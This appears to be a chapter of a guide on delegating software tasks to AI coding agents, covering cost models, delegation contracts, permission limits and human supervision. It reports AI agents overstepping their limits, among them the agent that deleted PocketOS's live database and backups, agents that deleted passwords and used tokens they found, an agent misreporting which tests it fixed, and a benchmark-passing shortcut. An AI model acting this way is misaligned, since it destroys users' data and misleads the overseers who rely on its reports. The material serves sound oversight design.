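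That still leaves some decisions where mistakes would be serious, slow to appear and hard to test for, such as how to divide customer data among several systems that the company will run for ten years. An agent can set out the options, but under a verify-first rule people would make the choice. That seems right as long as nobody can say what evidence would show that the agent chose well. The literal rule is too strict for decisions with less at stake, where a team should instead demand stronger evidence as the possible loss grows.

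### Trusting an agent with one kind of problem

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a person must assess to judge whether an agent is trustworthy in general. In the paper, the principal, the person who might delegate, is unsure of three things about the agent: its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment (how closely its goals match hers), and its reach (which problems and options it has access to).

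Suppose first that the agent shares her goals. She should be willing to hand it every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" it, a condition that Dorst and colleagues worked out in 2021:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

Here E(X) is the agent's estimate of X, and E_π is the principal's estimate, given what she has learned. If she learns that the agent expects a rewrite to save at least 100 hours, she must also expect it to save at least 100 hours. The same must hold for any other quantity that could affect any decision, which is more than most people would defer to a colleague.

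If the agent's goals may differ from hers, the condition also covers preferences. Suppose she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants. Whenever she would then expect one action to turn out better than another, the agent must prefer that action too. The standard is this strict because "every decision" includes choices between only two actions, and if she and the agent disagreed about which was better, the agent would pick the one she expects to turn out worse.

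An agent that puts slightly too much weight on making tests pass can do good work on most tasks and still weaken a test when that is the quickest way to finish. A team that delegates only tasks in which the agent cannot edit the tests will avoid this particular problem. When the work is limited in this way, the principal only needs the agent to do better than she would, on average, on the problems likely to arise.

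In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it shut. Bob may look into a different box first, which rules out one of the four amounts. Unlike Alice, he values each sum by its square root, so losing $400 counts as −20 for him and winning $225 counts as 15.

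Bob opens the box when he has ruled out −$400 or $25. Over the twelve possible cases, his choices earn Alice about $23 on average, so she gains by delegating to someone whose goals differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues then have Alice pay Bob a fixed fee of $50 and conclude that she should still delegate. This appears to be a mistake, because after the fee she would lose about $27 on average, compared with nothing if she leaves the box shut. Their scoring method counts avoided losses as gains and adds the fee to the losses Bob avoids, which overstates his usefulness. Alice would still gain by delegating at any fee below about $23.

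Delegating can also be worthwhile when the delegate has more options to choose from. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same goals and information, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three plus two better ones. If both choose sensibly, Alice earns an average of 0.67 per box and Bob earns 1.90. A coding agent might similarly inspect all 400 places where a program uses an outdated function, a job that nobody on the team would ever get round to. But wider access can also make things worse. An agent with the password to the live customer database can make mistakes that an agent with a test copy cannot, so the permissions an agent receives affect whether delegating is worthwhile.

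The theory assumes that both parties maximise expected value consistently, which Herrmann and colleagues concede is rarely true of people or neural networks. They argue that if universal delegation is this hard to justify with a rational and transparent agent, it must be harder with an opaque one. They also suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error whether delegating is worthwhile, though this works less well as the stakes rise. A team can learn a lot from 200 routine bug fixes, but botched changes to its customer database would do too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn.

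### Counting the cost in hours

None of this gives a team a number to compare. A simple rule does, if everything is in hours of work:

expected cost of delegating = assignment + check + (1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

Here p is the chance that the agent's work is right, d is the fraction of defects that the check catches, r is the cost of repairing a caught defect, and L is the loss from a missed one. The expression in square brackets is the average cost of a defective piece of work.

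The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the assignment takes 0.2 hours to write and the check takes 1 hour. The agent is right 80% of the time, the check catches 70% of defective work, and a repair takes 2 hours. Doing the task without the agent takes 4 hours and carries a 2% chance of causing the loss L.

If a missed defect takes 10 hours to deal with, defective work from the agent adds an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 hours. The agent's work is defective a fifth of the time, so defects add an average of 0.88 hours per task, bringing the total for delegating to 2.08 hours. Doing the task oneself takes an average of 4 + 0.02 × 10 = 4.2 hours. If a missed defect takes 200 hours to deal with, the totals are 13.48 hours for delegating and 8 hours for doing the task oneself.

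| Expected cost in hours (illustrative) | L = 10 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate without a check | 2.20 | 40.20 |
| Delegate, check catches 70% | 2.08 | 13.48 |
| Delegate, check catches 90% | 1.76 | 5.56 |
| Do it oneself | 4.20 | 8.00 |

With these numbers, the team should delegate and skip the check if a missed defect would set it back less than about 9 hours, which is the reasoning behind the complexity floor. If the loss would be between 9 and 63 hours, the team should delegate and check. Above 63 hours, it should do the task itself, because 6% of delegated tasks end in a missed defect (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 2% of the tasks it does itself.

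At L = 200, delegating is worthwhile only if the check catches more than about 84% of defective work, or if the agent is right more than about 89% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues also say, without giving numbers, that people may be cheaper than agents for high-consequence tasks because of the close monitoring involved.

The comparison slightly favors the agent because only its work gets a separate check. If a colleague also spends an hour checking the person's work, with the same 70% catch rate, the total for doing the task oneself at L = 200 falls from 8 hours to about 6.2. The check on the agent's work then has to catch about 90% of defective work for delegating to have the lower total.

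A bigger problem is that the rule applies the same catch rate and the same loss to every defect. Checks tend to catch obvious failures, such as a page that crashes, and miss quiet ones, such as a single-use link that works twice. If the missed defects also cause the largest losses, the rule underestimates the losses from delegation. An average can also hide a small chance of a loss that the company would not survive. It also doesn't account for who bears the loss, which may be a customer whose account is stolen and who had no say in how long the check should take.

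The rule also treats an hour of checking like any other hour, but a team with a long review queue should count it as more than an hour. The rule compares delegation only with doing the work by hand. Some tasks are worth 2 hours of someone's time but not 4, so the alternative to delegating them is leaving them undone.

The rule also leaves out the effect of delegation on people's skills. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who hand over all their routine work may lose the ability to judge the results, and suggest giving them some tasks that an agent could do. Because d depends on someone still knowing what a correct change looks like, there is a reason to do this even when it looks wasteful under the rule. Both p and d are guesses until a team estimates them from records of past work. Rough guesses can be enough in easy cases, since at L = 10 delegating is better for almost any plausible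 values.

### How much work Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development it now delegates to AI. In September 2026 it published a prototype, the R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without people. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AL5 system would find a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution.

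Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated under close direction on roughly another two-thirds, since more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. A model could easily overrate its own part in a project or accept a confident progress report without checking it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the method stayed the same, the rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, although newer models might also rate more generously.

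The levels describe how much direction people give and say little about what is at stake. Leading the tidying of old test files and leading the design of a training run would both count as AL4. Still, an agent working from a high-level prompt makes decisions that nobody listed, so a rise to 26% in six months suggests that Anthropic's staff now leave many more choices to Claude. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes also tracking other things, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions, which would show more about whether people can keep up.

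The index also doesn't measure speed, although Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls it the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. METR has since studied speed directly, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the published report, and McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

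## Writing the assignment and limiting the agent's authority

Once a team has decided what to delegate, someone has to write the assignment and choose which files, commands and accounts the agent can use. People often confuse these two jobs because an assignment can include sentences like "don't touch the live database" that look like restrictions, but the agent can still change the database if it has the password.

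### The four parts of a delegation contract

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) divides a delegation contract into task, authority, work package and acceptance context. The task includes the objective, the scope, what the agent should leave alone and what counts as success. The authority covers the files the agent may change, the commands it may run and the actions it must not take. The work package is the changed code and the evidence for it, and the acceptance context specifies who reviews the work and by what criteria.

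Every delegation has these four parts, even if nobody writes them down. If a programmer types only "fix the reset link", the agent has whatever authority its account permits, and the reviewer decides on the acceptance criteria later.

*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) also uses "delegation contract" to mean an internal record of what an AI system may do in a recurring business process, not a legal agreement. Its version adds triggers that make the system stop and refer a case to a person, and a new review of the system's authority whenever the model, its instructions or the connected systems change. Holmström sees little need for a contract when someone uses AI for brainstorming or a one-off draft, because nothing happens until a person acts on the result.

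### A specimen assignment

Suppose the company with the password-reset page discovers that each link works twice and wants an agent to fix this. The illustrative assignment below uses headings close to Schmalbach's.

| Heading | Text of the assignment |
|---|---|
| Objective | A reset link must work once. After a customer has used it to set a new password, the link must show the "expired" page and must not change the password again. |
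| Non-goals | Do not change how long links stay valid, the wording of the emails or the login page. |
| Files you may edit | `accounts/reset.py` and a new file, `tests/test_single_use.py`. You may read the rest of the repository. |
| Commands you may run | The test suite, and Git commands that only display history or differences. |
| Forbidden actions | Changing existing tests, adding libraries, altering the structure of the database, connecting to any live system. If the fix seems to need one of these, stop and ask. |
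| Evidence to return | Each changed file and why you changed it, the commands you ran, the new tests' results before and after the fix, known limitations, and any choice this assignment left open. |
| Acceptance criteria | The new tests fail on the old code and pass on the new code. All existing tests pass. If two requests use the same link at the same moment, only one succeeds. A programmer who knows the login code approves the change. |

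The criterion about simultaneous requests is meant to prevent a likely mistake. The obvious fix checks whether someone has used the link, changes the password and then marks the link as used. Two requests that arrive together can both pass the check before either marks the link as used. A test that opens the link twice in a row would miss this.

The agent puts new tests in a separate file so that the team can make the existing test files read-only. If it had to add tests to an existing file, it would need permission to edit that file, and the instructions in the assignment would be the only safeguard against changes to the old tests there.

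### What contracts changed in a pilot study

Schmalbach tested whether contracts like this improve the results. He used a web application of about 600 lines, built for the study, and ten tasks of five kinds: repairing code that fails a test, fixing faulty input checks, writing missing tests, tidying code and correcting documentation. In one task, the sign-up form rejected email addresses containing a plus sign.

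Agents running on two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, did each task once from an ordinary request and once from a contract. The ordinary requests were as good as those a competent colleague would write. Sonnet then repeated the whole set, which made 30 matched pairs. Four more runs used a contract with a fixed template for the report, bringing the total to 64 runs.

Hidden tests checked the code. When the task was to write tests, the study put a fault into the application and checked whether the agent's tests caught it, a technique called mutation testing. Three AI reviewers also scored each work package without being told which kind of assignment had produced it, for a total of 192 reviews.

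| Average or share of 30 runs | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of evidence (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reports giving a reason for each changed file | 7% | 93% |
| Reports stating known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Reports stating remaining risks | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens used | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Running time in seconds | 32.7 | 45.2 |

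Tokens are the small units of text that models process and AI companies charge for. The contract raised token use by 13% and running time by 38%. The evidence score rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none.

The contract could not improve the code's measured results, because all 64 runs passed the hidden checks and no agent edited a file it shouldn't have. It did make the work easier to review, judging by the reviewers' scores. Part of that gain was almost automatic, because the contract required agents to report their reasons, commands and limitations, and the reviewers then scored whether the reports contained enough evidence. The more useful finding is that agents rarely volunteer such evidence but nearly always supply it when asked. They listed the remaining risks in all four runs that used a template requesting them, and in none of the other 60.

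The tasks were so easy that there was no defective work for reviewers to catch, so nobody knows whether the extra evidence helps them catch more defects. It could even cause them to catch fewer, if they trust a bad change because the report looks thorough. Reports can also contain errors even when the code is correct. One agent claimed to have fixed four failing login tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers missed the error.

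The reviewers were also Claude models, as was the assistant that ran the study, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper. Comparing matched pairs cancels out any general bias toward Claude's work, but not a bias toward reports with many headings. Reviewers could also recognise a report that followed the contract's format. Human reviewers might rate the same reports differently. The average report more than doubled in length, and the study did not measure reading time, which matters a lot to a team with little time for review.

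Schmalbach says the effect was about twice as large for Haiku, the weaker model, as for Sonnet. On the evidence score it was only a third larger, with a gain of 1.00 point for Haiku and 0.75 for Sonnet. Stronger models may need less prompting to write a good report, but ten pairs on Haiku are a small sample for that conclusion.

### Harder tasks in a larger program

In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a Codex-based agent 40 maintenance tasks that agents often fail, in a real company's system of more than 2,900 files. The agent attempted each task twice, once with an ordinary request and once with a "boundary contract" added. The contract listed which files the agent could edit, which it should only read, which the task required and which it had to leave alone. A separate agent wrote each contract from prepared notes about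 the system, without seeing the expected answer.

The number of fully acceptable changes rose from 9 to 18 out of 40. Unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22, and necessary edits the agent missed fell from 62 to 34. On hard tasks, a more explicit assignment seems to improve the code as well as the report.

The list also helped the agent find the right files, which may explain much of the gain. To check this, Eun and colleagues looked at the 21 tasks where both versions of the agent edited at least one of the same files. Acceptable changes still rose from 7 to 11, and unnecessary edits fell from 29 to 9. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the agent could have found one right file and missed three others. They also ran each task only once per condition and judged the changes by reading them, with an AI system's help, instead of running the full test suite.

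Some runs failed because the list left out a file that the task needed. An agent can't finish the job properly in that case unless it ignores the list, which would make the list pointless. The specimen's "stop and ask" rule is one solution, though it takes some of a person's time.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A written instruction is part of the text the model reads. An enforced limit is a restriction that other software applies regardless of what the model produces. For example, "Edit only these two files" is an instruction, but it becomes an enforced limit if the operating system makes all other files read-only. The boundaries in Eun and colleagues' study were written instructions.

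*ContextCov* (2026) gives two reasons why agents break written rules. An agent may fail to consider the rule, or it may put finishing the task or copying the style of the surrounding code ahead of following it.

Written rules still do some good. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which they did something unauthorised. In one scenario, the folder held rubbish and the only copy of a live system's passwords, and three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords. Across 76 scenarios in Claude Code, removing a statement of what the user had authorised raised the rate of such runs from 0–4% to 16–21%, depending on the model. The effect was much smaller, 2.6 percentage points for one model, when the researchers also varied the wording and other details at random.

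The software around the model made a bigger difference. In the main set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. The researchers switched off permission checks, so the rates don't describe Claude Code as most people use it.

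*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a file of written rules with a gate, a program that inspects each request an agent sends and blocks the forbidden ones. The agents rarely tried anything forbidden, and the gate stopped every attempt. There were too few attempts to show whether the written rules discouraged them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that combining permission rules with purpose-built tools cut boundary violations by up to 52% without making agents worse at their tasks.

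Limits can't replace instructions, because many requirements are hard to express as permissions. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, says that limits work best where someone can define the boundary exactly. As a case where that is hard, it describes an agent that passes every test but makes the program harder to change. Similarly, an agent that is only allowed to edit `accounts/reset.py` can still write a bad fix there. But when a team can easily enforce a rule and breaking it would do serious damage, there is little reason to rely on the agent to follow it.

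### Five limits and the errors they prevent

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it had been working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent had an access token, a kind of password for programs, that also worked on the live system. The hosting company let a single command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Most of this account comes from the founder, Jeremy Crane, who blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. An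 agent at Replit had deleted a live database the year before.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, so that a mistaken command can't damage anything outside the task. If PocketOS's token had worked only in staging, the deletion would have failed. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that restricting which resources an agent can reach is more practical than restricting everything it might do. It also describes permissions that apply only under set conditions or expire after a set time. If a token expires when the task ends, the agent can't use it in later runs.

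Separating test and live systems prevents an agent from damaging a live system with a command that is often sensible in a test environment, such as deleting a database. The separation should include passwords, because an agent may use any it finds. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent repeatedly used an access token it had found in the repository. This behavior does much less harm if the test environment contains no live passwords.

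If an agent deletes data, a team can restore it from backups that the agent cannot reach. These backups need to be in a separate account that the agent's passwords cannot open. With such backups, PocketOS would still have had an outage and lost any changes made since the last backup, but it could have restored the rest. A team should also practise restoring its backups, since an untested backup may not work.

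Spending limits stop an agent from repeating an expensive action, such as renting another server every time a test fails. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) recommends them, along with other technical controls, because an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one. The bill may be large by the time someone looks at it. Limits can also be set on other actions that do harm in quantity. For example, a cap of 20 emails per run would prevent a faulty reset page from emailing every customer.

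Reversible operations help when an agent had permission to act and chose the right target, but the action was a mistake. Suppose a team tells an agent to delete accounts that nobody has used for a year, then learns that some belong to customers who rent a car every second summer. If the system hides deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, the team can restore them during that time. The delay uses storage and keeps personal data for longer. It also doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, like sending an email, so a person should approve those first if a mistake would matter.

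### How much detail to write

A vague assignment is most dangerous when it doesn't say exactly what the agent should act on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 tasks in running and releasing software, such as deleting an old branch, and phrased each one in 32 ways. When the request named the exact target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. When it used a phrase like "the old one", that figure fell to 8.6%. Vagueness about the action lowered the figure less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

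The agents barely considered danger. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread through a shared or live system. The study used fairly weak models by current standards and let them act without confirmation, so newer agents may do better. Naming the target is still worthwhile because it takes only a few seconds.

Other omissions cause different problems. In *AM-Bench* (2026), when the goal was underspecified, agents' completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. Agents that lacked background information used about 66,600 more tokens on average and were no more successful.

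In spec-driven development, at the other extreme, developers write a specification, a plan and a task list before the agent writes any code. Supporters argue that this lets people settle questions before the agent does. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lists 40 practices for finding gaps in these documents, and notes that a specification is the only thing developers can review before any code exists.

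There is little evidence that spec-driven development produces better software. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and studied 266 public repositories and discussions on Reddit. Most practitioners said specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. One team on Reddit had compared the method with direct prompting and found that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. The team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the main benefit may come from making developers work out what they want. If so, a shorter document might help nearly as much.

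People also have to read long specifications for them to be useful. Most of the practitioners who used these tools, rather than built them, read their specifications only in part or had other agents review them. An agent usually drafts the specification, so if no one reads it closely, the agent still makes the decisions that the specification was supposed to reserve for people.

A specification also has to stay true as the software changes. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a specification says that a session expires after 30 minutes. If the team later changes the limit to 60 without updating the document, the next agent to read it may change the code back to 30. They estimate that 77.6% of the specifications in their sample describe how to build the software as well as what it should do, and three-quarters of those name particular functions, files or library versions. A requirement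 such as "a reset link must work once" stays true when someone reorganises the code, but these details change. Specifications that include them therefore probably go out of date sooner, though the study didn't measure this.

Extra rules can also conflict. Dhuri's file contained instructions both to do exactly what the task required and to add a safeguard against duplicate requests, which his tasks did not require. Three agents followed the task, while the fourth added the safeguard and passed about a third fewer of the hidden tests, although its own tests passed.

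The cost rule from the previous section shows roughly when more detail is worthwhile. Suppose an extra hour of writing raises the chance that the agent's work is right from 80% to 90%, the other numbers stay the same, and a check catches 70% of defective work. If a missed defect would waste 200 hours, the expected total time for delegating falls from 13.48 hours to 8.34. If it would waste only 10 hours, the expected total rises from 2.08 hours to 2.64, so the extra hour of writing isn't worthwhile.

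Most of the practitioners who explained how they decided when to write a specification went by the size of the task, and only some considered the risk. Size is a poor guide. The single-use fix may be a few lines long, but it deserves a careful assignment because a mistake in it could let someone steal an account. A large internal report that nobody depends on may not need one.

An assignment about as long as the specimen seems a sensible default for most consequential changes. It names the target, the required behaviour and what must not change, and leaves the method to the agent. A team should add instructions about method only where the agent could not work them out, such as how to use an internal system with no public documentation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping lasting knowledge of this kind in a shared file and turning acceptance criteria into tests. A document can become outdated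 without anyone noticing, but if someone changes the session limit from 30 minutes to 60, a test that still expects 30 will fail, and a person can then decide whether the test or the new limit is right.

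## Supervising the agent while it works

An agent can stay within its access limits and still spend an hour building the wrong thing, so someone has to decide whether to watch it while it runs, when to stop it, and what to inspect before it continues.

### From autopilots to coding agents

Aircraft autopilots and industrial robots raised the same problem decades ago. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people oversee such machines, divided "human supervisory control" into five stages. The supervisor plans the goal and strategy, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it as it runs, intervenes when necessary, and learns lessons from the finished job to use in the next plan. If the supervisor changes the commands while intervening, they return to the teaching stage.

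In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) revised this scheme for agents that choose their own methods. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on tasks from the developers' own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised. The resulting framework has seven stages, which the table illustrates with examples from the repair of the reset link that worked twice.

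| Stage | What the developer does | Example | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria | Rejects a plan that would alter the database | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | Sees it rewriting the emails and tells it to leave them alone | Wait or Review, or Plan if the whole approach is wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Plans another task | Monitor or Review |
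| Review | Compares the finished work with what was wanted | Sends two requests at once and finds that both succeed | Teach, Manual Fix, Update Assets or a new task |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Describes the failed test | Monitor or Wait |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code by hand | Renames a confusing variable | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Records guidance for later tasks | Adds the rule about simultaneous requests to the project's instruction file | The next Plan |

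Developers revise a plan several times, often with the agent's help, before handing it over, and they check finished work in several ways before they trust it.

The biggest changes from Sheridan's scheme arise because agents can follow ordinary language. A written plan, such as a delegation contract, already serves as the instruction, so the Teach stage now covers only corrections. Developers also distinguished watching a run from judging its result, which Sheridan had treated as one stage. Waiting, which one participant spent watching YouTube, was also new.

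Participants saw Sheridan's diagram before drawing their own, which may have influenced their drawings. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found a similar range of work among developers, from setting limits and planning with the agent to monitoring it and reviewing its output.

### What supervisors struggle with

Park and colleagues then used the framework to analyse 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. They identified three demands that recur across several stages.

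Developers had to keep the agent's work in line with what they intended. Agents changed the success criteria partway through or added features nobody had requested. Correcting them could make this worse, because over a long session an agent may build each fix on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also had to enforce quality standards, since code that works can still be repetitive or hard to maintain. Finally, they had to keep understanding a program they were no longer writing. One developer occasionally rewrote a risky function by hand for this reason.

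Developers coped in three main ways. Many put more effort into planning. They asked the agent to interview them about missing details, listed things it must not do, and divided the work into small pieces, each with a one-line definition of "done". Others automated some of the supervision. One used a second agent to detect when the first was stuck. Another set up a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, to run the most relevant test after every edit and report any failure before the agent built on it. The third strategy was to make repeated corrections reusable. For example, a developer who was tired of writing the same review comment wrote a program to check for the problem instead.

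Of the 1,114 relevant excerpts in the 30 threads the researchers coded first, 366 concerned Review, 204 concerned Plan, and only 73 concerned Monitor. These counts measure what people discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers had also selected threads with many passages about supervision. They did not test whether any strategy works, and developers are more likely to post about agents that ran for days on a good plan than about agents that ran for days and produced poor work.

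### Approving each action

The arrangement that seems most cautious is for the agent to ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

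Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a separate AI check judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

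Fatigue seems to be part of the explanation. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting a live system may do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier evaluation, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In the cases it missed, the check usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't keep people safe but points out that the newer check still misses 11%. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

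Data from real use gives some support to the experiment's result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Permission requests are often hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the request did not make the command's effects clear. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything.

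People also approve requests just to get rid of them. In the small user study from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to do this. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reading requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts the agent. The habit may extend beyond permission requests, since *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people became more likely to approve agents' pull requests as they reviewed more of them.

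Approving each action can also fail when the user reads carefully, because every edit can look reasonable on its own while the agent builds something nobody wanted. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw agents go beyond the task while staying inside the folders they had permission to use.

### Watching and interrupting

A developer can instead let the agent act and stop it when something looks wrong. Developers seem to do this more as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have become better at recognising problems, or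 have delegated harder work that went wrong more often.

Interrupting an agent can prevent a lot of wasted work. If the agent fixing the reset link starts to rewrite the whole login system, stopping it after two minutes takes much less effort than reviewing the result an hour later. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds, and nobody can rely on reacting that fast.

People also cannot watch continuously when they run many agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). Its researchers could not have watched all of that agent time even if they had done nothing else.

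### Stopping at set points

A compromise is to let the agent work alone between agreed checkpoints. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue for checks before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action notifies the user but gives them no control.

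The team can specify some checkpoints in advance, such as approval of the plan. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two other kinds, in which the agent asks for help when it is uncertain or the software coordinating the work triggers a review because of unusual behaviour or rising costs. Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

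Cursor reports that its automatic review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. That helps the user concentrate, but it doesn't show that the mode interrupts at the right moments.

It is hard to predict which steps will be dangerous. An agent that has misunderstood the task may not ask for help or show any uncertainty in its output. Products also don't always make clear where their checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and public documents about agents and found that 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, while 37 clearly described monitoring records. Their sample was not representative, and some systems may have undocumented controls.

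For most consequential coding tasks, it makes sense for the developer to approve the plan, let an automatic check handle routine actions, and require a person's approval before anything irreversible. The developer can still look in on the run occasionally. In the change to password storage discussed earlier, the agent would stop once after the plan and again after the rehearsal, before it touches live data.

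### The Oversight Fallacy

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026) that putting a person in the loop does not make an agent safe. The person must know enough about what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide ways to intervene and neglect the rest, partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

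They illustrate the problem with Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. To answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading about as much text as a research paper. Better agents may be harder to supervise, because people relax when failures are rare. The supervisor then becomes what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had no means to prevent.

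Checking only the result can also fail. In one biology laboratory, an agent had to calculate each fruit fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average the results across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the benchmark's check. Researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the work.

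The best reply is that people supervise badly when they have to judge hundreds of obscure commands, but can do better with fewer, clearer decisions. Users rejected 39% of plans, which is some evidence for this, although it doesn't show that they rejected the right ones. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent took a lot of attention, but it made participants less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

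Unlike supervisors in many other fields, a developer can also undo most edits and run a test without understanding every step the agent took. Even the fruit-fly shortcut would have failed a test in which one fly moved much faster than the others.

Companies are already moving towards more selective oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that having people approve every action is becoming hard to sustain, and describes several alternatives. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

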